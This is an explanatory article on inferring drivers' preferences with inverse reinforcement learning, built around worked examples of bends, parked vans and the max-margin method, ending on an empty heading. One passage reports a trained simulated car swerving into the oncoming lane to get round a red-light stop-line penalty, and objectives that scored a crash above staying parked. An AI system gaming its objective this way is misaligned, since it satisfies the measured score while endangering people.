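# Inferring What Drivers Want from How They Drive

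## How a drive can be read as evidence of what the driver wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for finding the aims, and the balance among them, that would best explain a record of what someone did. Researchers have tried it on driving since at least 2004, partly because driving involves many small trade-offs and partly because anyone who builds a self-driving car has to decide what the car should aim for.

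A woman is driving home through town at a steady 40 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Well before a bend she lifts off the accelerator, and she goes round slowly enough that the shopping on the back seat stays put. Further on, a stopped van is half in her lane. She waits for an oncoming car to go by, then passes the van with two metres to spare. A passenger would probably conclude that she is careful, likes a comfortable ride and isn't in a hurry.

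The passenger has inferred what the driver cares about from what she did, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns that inference into a calculation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that a person's behaviour is the best possible by that person's own standards, and sought to recover the score it maximises. Later methods mostly relax this assumption, since nobody drives perfectly, even by their own standards.

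### Why not ask the driver?

A machine needs a driver's preferences in numbers, so asking the driver, though simpler than inferring them, may not be enough. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a highway driver balances: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, room for pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. To program this, someone has to specify exactly how much each matters relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. They grant in a footnote that the objective may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but that doesn't help a machine that has to compute it from positions and speeds. Jordan Alexander makes the same point in The Gradient's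 *Learning from humans*, using the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

Engineers who needed the numbers anyway have often guessed and adjusted. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published objectives for simulated cars that learn to drive by trial and error. Eight research teams told them how they had arrived at their numbers, and all eight had tuned them by hand until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues then compared two outcomes. In one the car drives halfway to its destination and crashes; in the other it never leaves its parking space. They could work out both scores for nine of the objectives, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. In effect, the credit for half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision. (One of the nine came from a racing game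 and perhaps shouldn't count.)

An objective can also put too much weight on safety. *DriveMind* (2025) describes one that penalizes only collisions, so the best strategy is often to stay put, and another whose large safety penalty produced a comfortable but overcautious ride.

An objective can also count the wrong thing, whatever weights it uses. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. On their map, the line crossed only the lane entering the junction, and the trained car sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and went around the end of it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Watching human drivers helps set the weights, but it would not by itself have fixed this problem, because a person still has to decide what the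 objective should count.

### Copying the driver or inferring the objective

A more direct way to use a recording of good driving is to copy it. The machine takes many thousands of moments, pairs what the driver could see with what she did to the wheel and pedals, and learns to do the same in similar moments. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, did this in a driving simulator and explains how it can go wrong. In training, the machine encounters only situations that a competent driver got into. Once it is driving, a small steering error can put it in a situation it has no example of, and the errors can compound. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, and a minute of driving at 20 decisions a second involves 1,200. Copying therefore works if the recordings include the situations that the machine later encounters,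 as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also concludes. *DriveMLP* (2026) adds that plain copying evaluates each action in isolation from its consequences.

An objective concerns the consequences of driving a certain way, so it can apply in situations the observer never recorded. Suppose that the next day the van has gone, a builder's skip stands a little further out, and a bus is coming the other way. None of the recorded steering fits this scene. But if the observer has worked out how much delay this driver accepts for a given amount of room, a planning program can use that trade-off to score the ways past the skip. Abbeel and Ng gave much the same reason for not replaying a driver's path on the highway, where the pattern of traffic is different every time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) claims more generally that preferences transfer better than a rule for acting, because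 even slight changes in the environment can make the rule fail.

Economists use the same idea under another name. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation. Past sales alone therefore cannot show what Danes would do under a low tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict their choices under a lower one.

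It is less clear how far the argument holds in actual driving. Kieto's copied driver learned from about 3.3 hours of recordings, then drove for hours without a collision and also coped with a simulated town it had never seen. This counts against the view that copying must fail outside its training data, though there was no other traffic, and Kieto observed the success in the new town without measuring it. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports better generalisation for its method, but compares it with other IRL methods and not with copying. Inferring objectives also raises a theoretical concern, because Rawat and Rust show that two objectives can predict identical behaviour in the old environment and different behaviour in a new one. An inferred objective is therefore reliable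 in a new environment only if it is the right one.

Another objection to IRL is the amount of computation it requires. *DriveMLP* calls several IRL methods computationally prohibitive at the scale of nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. But Rawat and Rust describe an IRL model of route choice, a simpler problem, that Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips, so a large dataset does not by itself rule out IRL.

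### From a recording to a score

The calculation needs a few terms. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of human driving from which a learner tries to infer an objective; the drive home would be one. A *trajectory* is the path of the car together with its timing, which is enough to compute speed and acceleration. A *feature* is a number computed from a trajectory, such as average speed or closeness to other cars. A *weight* is how much a feature counts, for or against, in the driver's assumed objective. The objective itself is a *reward function*, a score for the driver to maximise, and in nearly all of this work it is a weighted sum of features:

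$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Some researchers write a *cost function* instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Once someone has chosen the features, IRL means finding the weights from known trajectories. A person's habitual trade-off among the features is their *driving style*. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own random weights and got a population with the range of driving behaviour they intended. IRL does the reverse, inferring the weights from the behaviour.

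What people care about may not fit a weighted sum of features. Abbeel and Ng reply that a weighted sum is not much of a restriction if the list of features is rich enough, which is true, but a longer list also leaves more weights to find. The meaning of a weight also depends on the feature's units, since a weight of 2 per metre is different from a weight of 2 per kilometre, so raw weights from different studies are seldom comparable. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) fitted weights to people driving small indoor vehicles in pairs. They divided each feature by a typical scale (0.2 m/s for speed, 0.3 m for the gap between the vehicles) so that equal weights meant equal influence.

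The other ingredient is an account of how people choose. If drivers always took the option with the highest reward, a single careless moment would be enough to rule out the correct weights. The usual remedy is the *noisy-choice model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which a driver picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{trajectory})}}{\text{sum of } e^{R} \text{ over all the available trajectories}}$$

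In a simplified version of the parked van example, the driver has only two ways past. She can wait for the oncoming car, lose three seconds, and pass with two metres of clearance, or she can go at once, lose one second, and pass with one metre. Closeness here is one divided by the distance. A patient driver and a hurried driver both give closeness a weight of −4, but the patient one gives each second of delay a weight of −0.5 and the hurried one −1.5.

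| Option | Delay | Closeness | Patient driver's reward | Hurried driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, pass at 2 m | 3 s | 0.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Go now, pass at 1 m | 1 s | 1.0 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

The patient driver's rewards differ by 1 in favour of waiting, so she waits with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. The hurried driver's rewards differ by 1 in favour of going, so she waits only 27% of the time. A single wait is therefore 2.7 times as likely from the patient driver as from the hurried one. If an observer sees a driver wait at three vans in a row, the ratio rises to about 20. If she then squeezes past a fourth, it falls to about 7, which is still evidence that she is the patient driver.

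The same arithmetic shows that choices don't fully reveal a driver's rewards. Adding 10 points to both options for getting home at all leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in reward. Doubling the patient driver's weights makes her wait 88% of the time, so the overall size of the weights partly measures how consistent she is. A driver with −1.5 for each second and −8 for closeness would wait exactly as often as the patient driver with her original weights. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the available observations could single out one reward function among the candidates, and choices between these two options could not.

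Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the noise to factors that people respond to but the observer cannot see, while some IRL work treats it as error. The formula is much the same under either interpretation, but the difference matters for the driver who squeezed past the fourth van. She may have been responding to an ambulance behind her, or she may have misjudged the gap.

### Speed, smoothness and clearance

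*SocialTraj* (2025) assumes that a trajectory reflects how the driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort. Most driving studies choose their features based on a similar assumption, and the exact formulas for those features matter more than one might expect.

For speed, Wu and colleagues take the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed, which they set at the speed limit, then square it and average it over the drive. This term mixes an urge to drive fast with respect for the rules, though a heavy weight on it is usually read as haste. It also treats 40 km/h and 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as equally far off, so a driver who prefers 40 would appear not to care much about her speed.

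Smoothness is usually measured by squared acceleration and squared *jerk*, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a driver builds up to braking at 2 m/s². If she takes half a second, the jerk is 4 m/s³; if she takes two seconds, it is 1 m/s³, and the total squared jerk is a quarter as much. In bends, the measure is *lateral* (sideways) *acceleration*, which equals speed squared divided by the radius, so taking a bend at half the speed cuts it to a quarter. Low values of all these are taken as a sign that the driver wants comfort. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also connect them with efficiency, and Wu and colleagues note that acceleration is related to power consumption, so a driver who accelerates gently may be trying to save fuel.

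*Clearance* is the distance a driver leaves to other cars, people or obstacles, and researchers generally take a large clearance as a sign of caution. The simplest measure of closeness is one divided by the distance. Wu and colleagues use a decaying exponential of the shortest distance they expect over the next second. With distance in metres, that gives about 0.14 at two metres and 0.00005 at ten, so extra room beyond a few metres barely changes the measure, whereas one divided by the distance still falls by half between ten metres and twenty. Sun and colleagues scale the distance by the car's length and width, so a metre of room at the side counts for more than a metre in front.

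A common measure of how closely a driver follows another car is *time headway*, the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed. Thirty metres is two seconds at 15 m/s but one second at 30 m/s, which leaves far less time to react. People don't always want more room. The pairs in Morales and Ferreri's study kept about 1.4 m apart while they talked, so the feature there had to be the departure from a preferred distance.

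### Only where the driver had a choice

In all of these readings, a feature is evidence of a preference only where the driver could have done otherwise. If a slow bus had held the woman at 40 km/h all the way home, we could not tell from her speed how much of a hurry she was in. The same condition follows from the noisy-choice formula, because if every available trajectory has the same speed, the speed term adds the same amount to every reward and cancels, whatever its weight.

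An experiment can remove a driver's choice by design. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator the car always travelled at 25 m/s, so their demonstrations carry no information about preferred speed. A choice may also exist but rarely appear in the data. Morales and Ferreri's drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, and a fit to typical moments would have assigned no penalty to standing still. Morales and Ferreri therefore drew a quarter of their 900 samples from moments below 0.6 m/s.

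The observer also has to supply the options the driver turned down, because no recording contains them. Wu and colleagues generate alternative trajectories with the same start and goal as the real one. If the options include a gap the driver couldn't see, or leave out the one she was considering, the mistake will distort the weights. The weights may also depend as much on the manoeuvre as on the person. Sun and colleagues suggest that someone merging behind another car might care more about comfort and less about speed than someone merging ahead of it.

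Even a sound inference concerns only how a person drives, which may differ from how she thinks she drives and how she wants to be driven. She may sincerely describe herself as brisk when she isn't. The maker of a self-driving car most needs to know how she wants to be driven, and some passengers have wanted a car to drive more cautiously than they do. One reason is that a driver who brakes late knows the braking is coming, while a passenger finds out when it starts. Another is that a driver who leaves two metres between her car and a van may do so because she doesn't trust her sense of the car's width, and she might be content with one metre if a machine were measuring it.

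## One slow turn and four explanations for it

A driver's decision to go slower than she could have may fit several motives equally well. In an invented example, a driver takes a right-angle bend at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The bend is a quarter of a circle with a radius of 20 metres, so it is 31.4 metres long. As far as an observer can tell, she could also have taken it at 6.5 or 8 m/s. The example allows only these three speeds to keep the arithmetic short.

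Her lateral acceleration at 5 m/s is 25/20, or 1.25 m/s². At 6.5 m/s it would be 2.11 m/s², and at 8 m/s it would be 3.2 m/s².

### Comfort, or a liking for 5 m/s

Perhaps she wants to get round quickly but dislikes being pushed sideways. A simple reward function for this motive takes off one point for each second and one for each unit of squared lateral acceleration:

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = -(\text{seconds taken}) - (\text{lateral acceleration})^2$$

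Or perhaps she likes going at 5 m/s on any road, and the bend has nothing to do with it:

$$R_{\text{slowness}} = -0.65 \times (\text{speed} - 5)^2$$

| Speed | Time | Lateral acceleration | Comfort reward | Slowness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.283 s | 1.25 m/s² | −6.283 − 1.563 = −7.846 | 0 |
| 6.5 m/s | 4.833 s | 2.11 m/s² | −4.833 − 4.463 = −9.296 | −1.463 |
| 8 m/s | 3.927 s | 3.20 m/s² | −3.927 − 10.240 = −14.167 | −5.850 |

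The noisy-choice model turns the differences between these rewards into probabilities. Measured from the slow option, the differences for comfort are 0, −1.450 and −6.321, and their exponentials are 1, 0.235 and 0.002. The probability of the slow choice is therefore

$$P(5\text{ m/s}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.235 + 0.002} \approx 0.81$$

For slowness the differences are 0, −1.463 and −5.850, the exponentials are 1, 0.232 and 0.003, and the probability is again about 0.81. So the slow turn gives the observer almost no reason to prefer one motive to the other.

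The match depends on the weight of 0.65, but an IRL program could easily produce the same match by itself. If it had many drives round this bend and speed as its only feature, it would adjust the weight until its predicted choices were as close as possible to the real ones, whatever the driver's reason for them.

### The same driver on a straight road

Suppose the observer then sees her on a straight road, also 31.4 metres long, with the same three speeds available. The times are the same, but the lateral acceleration is zero at every speed, so the comfort reward is just minus the time. Relative to the slow option, the rewards are 0, +1.450 and +2.356. Their exponentials are 1, 4.26 and 10.55, so the probability of the slow choice drops to 1/15.81, or about 0.06. A driver who only wanted comfort would usually speed up. A driver who likes 5 m/s would still choose it with probability 0.81,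 because her rewards for the three speeds are the same as on the curve.

If she drives slowly on the straight, that is 0.81/0.06 times as likely under slowness as under comfort, or about 13 to 1 using the unrounded figures. The observer's final odds also depend on what they believed beforehand. Someone who initially thought comfort 20 times as plausible as slowness would still lean slightly towards comfort. If she drives at 8 m/s instead, the evidence supports comfort by about 286 to 1.

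Where a demonstration happens can matter far more than how many there are. Each slow turn round the original bend favours slowness over comfort by a factor of only 1.0014, so it would take about 1,760 of them in a row to match one slow drive on the straight. A gentler bend would also help. On a quarter-circle with a radius of 40 metres, a driver who wants comfort would choose to go slowly with a probability of only 0.04, so a slow turn there favours slowness over comfort by about 18 to 1.

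### A slow car, or a belief about ice

Both of these motives are preferences, but she may have been slow for another reason, such as a circumstance the recording doesn't show (a slow car in front, or a device that caps her speed). Then 5 m/s was her only option, and its probability is 1 whatever she wants. Watching her on a straight road doesn't help much, because the slow car may still be in front of her. One slow straight drive favours the slow car over a liking for 5 m/s by only 1/0.81, or about 1.2 to 1. It would help to see the road ahead of her, or to watch her drive after the other car has turned off.

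*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and plan their days, warns that a flexible reward can reflect unavailable alternatives, observation errors and congestion as well as preferences. In this example, a program with no record of the car in front would infer that the driver likes going slowly. That reward would fit the data well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is right.

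She may instead believe the road is icy. Suppose she wants comfort as before, but also takes off half a point for each metre she thinks she would need to stop. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. If she thinks ice limits her braking to 1.5 m/s², she expects to need 8.3 metres from 5 m/s, 14.1 metres from 6.5 m/s and 21.3 metres from 8 m/s. On the straight road, this belief raises the probability of the slow choice to about 0.80, almost the same as for a driver who likes 5 m/s. On a warm day, when she thinks she can brake at 7.5 m/s², each distance is a fifth as long and the probability falls to about 0.16.

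The table gives the probability of the slow choice under each explanation. The driver behind the slow car has the same comfort reward as the driver in the first row.

| Explanation | Bend | Straight, same conditions | Straight, clear road and warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Liking for 5 m/s | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Slow car ahead | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Belief in ice | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

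If she still drives slowly on a clear road on a warm day, that counts against every explanation except that she likes driving at 5 m/s. If she speeds up, the observer could watch her on a clear road on a frosty morning. A driver who fears ice would slow down again, while one who had only been stuck behind another car would not. The observer could also ask her why she drove slowly, which might be simpler.

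Beliefs are especially hard to infer because a difference in belief can exactly offset a difference in preference. A driver who thinks she can brake at only 1.5 m/s² and takes off 0.5 points per metre behaves just like one who knows she can brake at 7.5 m/s² and takes off 2.5. The first driver expects stopping distances five times longer but gives each metre one fifth of the weight, so the penalties are equal. Changing the shape of the road would not distinguish the two, so the observer has to see how the driver behaves when her belief changes. Rawat and Rust describe economists' attempts to estimate beliefs along with preferences, and other researchers have tried to infer attitudes to risk and hidden constraints from how people drive.

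This explanation depends on what she believes about the road, even if she is wrong. If the road was dry, an observer who measured its grip and assumed she knew it too would mistake her for someone terrified of long stopping distances.

### One motive can produce two signals

A driver can choose her line through a bend as well as her speed. Suppose she takes the original bend at 6.5 m/s but keeps two metres further out, on a radius of 22 metres. Her lateral acceleration falls from 2.11 to 1.92 m/s², which saves 0.77 points of discomfort. The path is 3.1 metres longer, which adds 0.48 seconds. She comes out 0.29 points ahead, so if these were her only two lines, a driver who wants comfort would take the wider one about 57% of the time.

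If a car is parked on the inside of the bend, the wider line also takes her two metres further from it. An observer who measures smoothness and clearance would see her do well on both and might conclude that she is both gentle and cautious. But the comfort reward contains nothing about other cars. Smoothness and clearance change together on this bend, so the observer can't tell how much each one influenced her choice. A car parked on the outside would help, because the wider line would then give her more comfort but less clearance.

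### What more driving cannot settle

Some ambiguities don't depend on the road at all. One of them already came up with the parked van: larger weights look the same as greater consistency. If a number σ stands for the noise and divides every reward, doubling the weights is exactly the same as halving the noise:

$$e^{2R/\sigma} = e^{R/(\sigma/2)}$$

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) deal with this by convention, setting the noise to 1 and measuring rewards in units of it. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers the units. If a driver is tired and erratic one evening, her fitted weights will shrink, but that wouldn't mean she had stopped caring about comfort.

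A more extreme ambiguity appears if we assume that drivers never make mistakes. A constant reward, the same for everything the driver could do, makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. They propose picking a reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the constant reward, but it chooses among rewards that all fit the behaviour, and the one chosen may not be the driver's own.

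The noisy-choice model removes this particular problem, a point *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses when it argues that IRL isn't always hopelessly ambiguous. Under noisy choice, a driver with a constant reward would pick each of the three speeds a third of the time, so five slow turns in a row would be about 84 times as likely from a driver who wants comfort as from one with a constant reward.

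But the noisy-choice model is an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without any such assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. They show that any reward function, paired with a suitable planner, would produce exactly what the person did.

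Suppose the driver on the bend loves being thrown sideways and wasting time, but tends to choose whatever she would enjoy least. The signs of her reward and her planner are both reversed, and the reversals cancel. She makes each choice with the same probability as a sensible driver who wants comfort, on this bend and on every other road. An observer can't tell the two drivers apart by watching more drives on more roads, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the observer can predict everything she will do.

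Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us reject silly ones like this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, so the backwards driver is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, the driver wants nothing and just behaves this way, and in another, her only desire at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing.

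They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer than these, because it would have to state the size of each of her biases. They support this conjecture with evidence of how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is one character long. This seems a weak objection, because someone would already have to know the true account to design that language.

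In practice the backwards driver is easy to dismiss, and everyone who uses the noisy-choice model has already done so. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that we should dismiss her, but they argue that our grounds for doing so are what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from watching her drive. They note that people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, and infer that people must share such assumptions. The 13 to 1 on the straight road also depends on a normative assumption, that she chooses what she likes more often than what she doesn't.

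The harder cases are drivers who are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs, forgetfulness and limited planning among the ways people systematically fall short of rationality. The driver who wrongly believes the road is icy is one such case, and a driver who misjudges how sharp a bend is is another. Assuming that people are roughly sensible rules out the backwards driver but not these two.

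### Choosing where to watch

If the observer accepts the noisy-choice model, varied situations can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices in their setting. Demonstrations from the same environment can do this too if the person discounts future rewards at two different rates.

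Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, give a way to think about what makes environments "sufficiently different." They look at the differences in features between the trajectories that an environment allows. If a second environment allows a kind of difference that the first doesn't, data from both can rule out some wrong reward functions that even unlimited data from the first can't. On the straight road, for example, every trajectory has zero lateral acceleration, so even a million drives would leave the weight on lateral acceleration completely unknown. The straight road was a good test only because the observer was asking whether the driver liked going 5 m/s.

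Larian and colleagues tested a method that first picks environments that complement each other and then picks what to show in each. They generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward and different layouts, and kept ten for testing. A program that learned a reward from the selected examples made perfect choices in the ten test worlds. Its choices were substantially worse when it learned from the same number of examples spread evenly. However, the method assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it efficiently. Someone watching a driver doesn't know the reward and would have to guess which roads will be informative.

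*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder problem. Its method first collects expert demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once these give a rough estimate of the reward, it chooses the environment where the next demonstration should be most informative. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial round did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100.

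The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are useful because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach. The driving equivalent might be watching someone who has nowhere in particular to go.

Varied environments don't always help. When Villin and colleagues used environments that all revealed the same things about the reward, every method did about equally well, much as watching 1,760 turns round the same bend adds little to watching the first. They also proved that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, the resulting error won't shrink, no matter how many demonstrations the program sees.

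Villin and colleagues compared inferring an objective with just copying the behaviour. They trained several methods on 100 demonstrations, tested them in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss of reward. When the training environments differed from one another in uneven ways, the largest loss for IRL was 0.13 if the program chose which environments to watch, 0.20 if it cycled through them, and 0.24 if the demonstrations came from only one. Copying behaviour from one environment gave a loss of 0.20. So an inferred reward carried over better than copied behaviour only when the demonstrations came from well-chosen environments. All the experts were simulated and followed the noisy-choice model exactly, and the program was given the noise level. If an expert departs from the model, Villin and colleagues show that the extra error is proportional to how far her choices fall short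 of the model's ideal.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Often the observer can't choose where a person drives and has to work with existing recordings. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters then depends on the purpose. Comfort and a liking for 5 m/s both predict the same speed on the same bend in the same conditions, so a traffic engineer who only wants to predict that speed doesn't need to know which explanation is true. A carmaker who wants to know how fast this driver would like to go on a straight road does need to know, because the two explanations imply different speeds there.

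One response is to keep every reward function that fits, a collection researchers call the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from several imperfect people. For each person, they need an upper limit on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then keep only the reward functions under which everyone is within her limit. Adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Because they don't assume noisy choice, the constant reward always stays in the set, and they need a further rule to remove it. A bigger difficulty for driving is that the method assumes everyone has the same goal and differs only in how well they achieve it, which isn't true of two drivers with different tastes.

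Someone still has to make a choice from the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the least bad worst case and reporting how bad that case is. They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road that has a ball, a square or a triangle in some places, and a person called Alice who values each object differently. The task was to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of evidence about her tastes, the answers that still fitted ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence hadn't settled which direction she preferred. Choosing the middle of the range, 0.20, limits the error to at most 0.82. Picking any reward that fitted, as most existing methods do, could have given an error of 1.64.

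The same approach works for the driver on the bend. Suppose an observer has seen only her slow turn and has narrowed the explanations to comfort and a liking for 5 m/s. A self-driving car now has to choose a speed for her on the straight road. The table shows how many points she would lose compared with driving at her favourite speed.

| Car's speed | Loss if she wants comfort | Loss if she likes 5 m/s | Worst case |
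|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.36 | 0 | 2.36 |
| 6.5 m/s | 0.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 8 m/s | 0 | 5.85 | 5.85 |

The cautious choice is 6.5 m/s, which isn't her favourite speed under either explanation. (Comparing the two columns assumes that a point means the same in both, which here depends on the convention that sets the noise to 1.)

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and they prefer to average over the feasible set. If we give the two explanations equal weight, the average loss is 1.18 points at both 5 and 6.5 m/s, so the decision depends on which explanation seems slightly more plausible. Equal weights may not be a neutral starting point. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all reward functions in a range as equally likely can favour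 some kinds of behaviour before we have observed the person. Their method corrects for this by making every possible pattern of behaviour equally likely at the start. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the person, but we usually know something about drivers, for instance that few of them would choose to do 18 km/h on an empty, dry, straight road.

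## Minutes of driving in a simulator and a parking lot

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng proved that, despite this ambiguity, a program can drive as well as a person does by that person's own standards without working out what those standards are. They then tested their method on a simulated highway, where they gave the program two minutes of example driving for each of five styles.

The highway had three lanes, and the car could also drive off the road on either side. One of the two authors drove, and the simulator ran at ten steps a second, giving 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars there. The "right lane nasty" driver stayed off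 the road except to hit cars in the right lane. In the last style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars.

Fifteen yes-or-no features described each moment. Five recorded which of the three lanes the car was in, or whether it was off the road on the left or right. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to a whole car length, with zero meaning a collision.

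This leaves out much of what a passenger would notice. The driver couldn't show haste, because the speed was fixed, or a concern for comfort, because the driver only chose where to go and the simulator steered there smoothly. Since every other car was slower and the driver couldn't brake, even a careful driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The nice driver was off the road on the right for 79 of the 1,200 samples, or about eight seconds.

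### Matching the driver's totals

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation the car might meet. Abbeel and Ng summarise a policy by its *feature expectations*, the totals it would build up on average, one for each feature:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here φ(s_t) is the list of features at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. If γ is 0.99, a feature that is on at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

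The reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. Two policies with equal totals therefore have equal expected rewards under any weights, just as two baskets of the same groceries cost the same as each other in any shop. By matching the driver's totals, the program can match the driver's expected reward without knowing the weights.

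The match needn't be exact. Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. If the distance between the program's totals and the driver's is at most ε, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_{\text{driver}}| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_{\text{driver}}\| \le \varepsilon$$

so the program does at most ε worse than the driver by her own standards. This covers only standards that are a weighted sum of the chosen features. If she also cares about something the features leave out, the possible shortfall grows with how much it matters to her.

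To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng use a loop that they call the max-margin method:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy tried so far by the largest possible margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy for a given reward, to get the best policy under these weights. Compute its totals and go back to step 2.

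This invented example has two features and only three ways to drive, and it uses shares of time instead of the discounted totals.

| Way of driving | Time in the right lane | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off the road | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the right lane whatever happens | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Use the right lane but dodge other cars | 0.7 | 0 |

The driver dodges to avoid collisions. The program starts with the policy of staying off the road. This differs from her driving only in the right-lane column, so the program first guesses that she cares only about being in the right lane. The best policy under that guess is to stay in the right lane whatever happens, which leads to collisions.

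The new weights must score her driving above both policies by the widest possible margin. To find them, the program compares her driving with the closest mixture of the two, which is 69% the right-lane policy and 31% the off-road policy. She spends 0.007 more of her time in the right lane than the mixture does and 0.069 less in collisions, so the new weights are about +0.1 for the right lane and −1 for collisions. Dodging is the best policy under these weights. The program's totals now equal hers, so it stops.

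The program drives as she does, but it hasn't measured how much she dislikes collisions. Dodging is the best choice for anyone who minds a second of collision more than three times as much as they value a second in the right lane, so her true ratio could be 4 or 4,000. The ratio of 10 depends partly on the traffic. If there were fewer cars, and staying in the right lane meant collisions only 5% of the time, the same loop would give a ratio of 20 for a driver who behaved the same way.

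Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching the totals, not on recovering the reward, and Rawat and Rust still describe the method that way. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop always ends within a limited number of rounds.

When the loop ends, the program has a set of policies, at least one of which is nearly as good as the driver under her true reward. The program can't identify which one without the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that an engineer look through the policies and choose, and they show that the engineer needs to examine at most one more policy than there are features. In the driving experiments, they ran the loop for 30 rounds and chose by inspection, so the result depended partly on human judgement about what each driving style should look like.

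The alternative is to mix the policies, picking one at random before each trip with probabilities that make the average totals match. The guarantee also holds for the mixture, but the individual trips can look unlike the driver's. If she spends half of every trip in the left lane and half in the right, a program could match her totals on average by tossing a coin before each trip and staying in one lane throughout. If the features capture everything she cares about, she shouldn't mind, though most people would probably take this as a sign that a feature is missing.

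### A driver who ignores other cars seems to like hitting them

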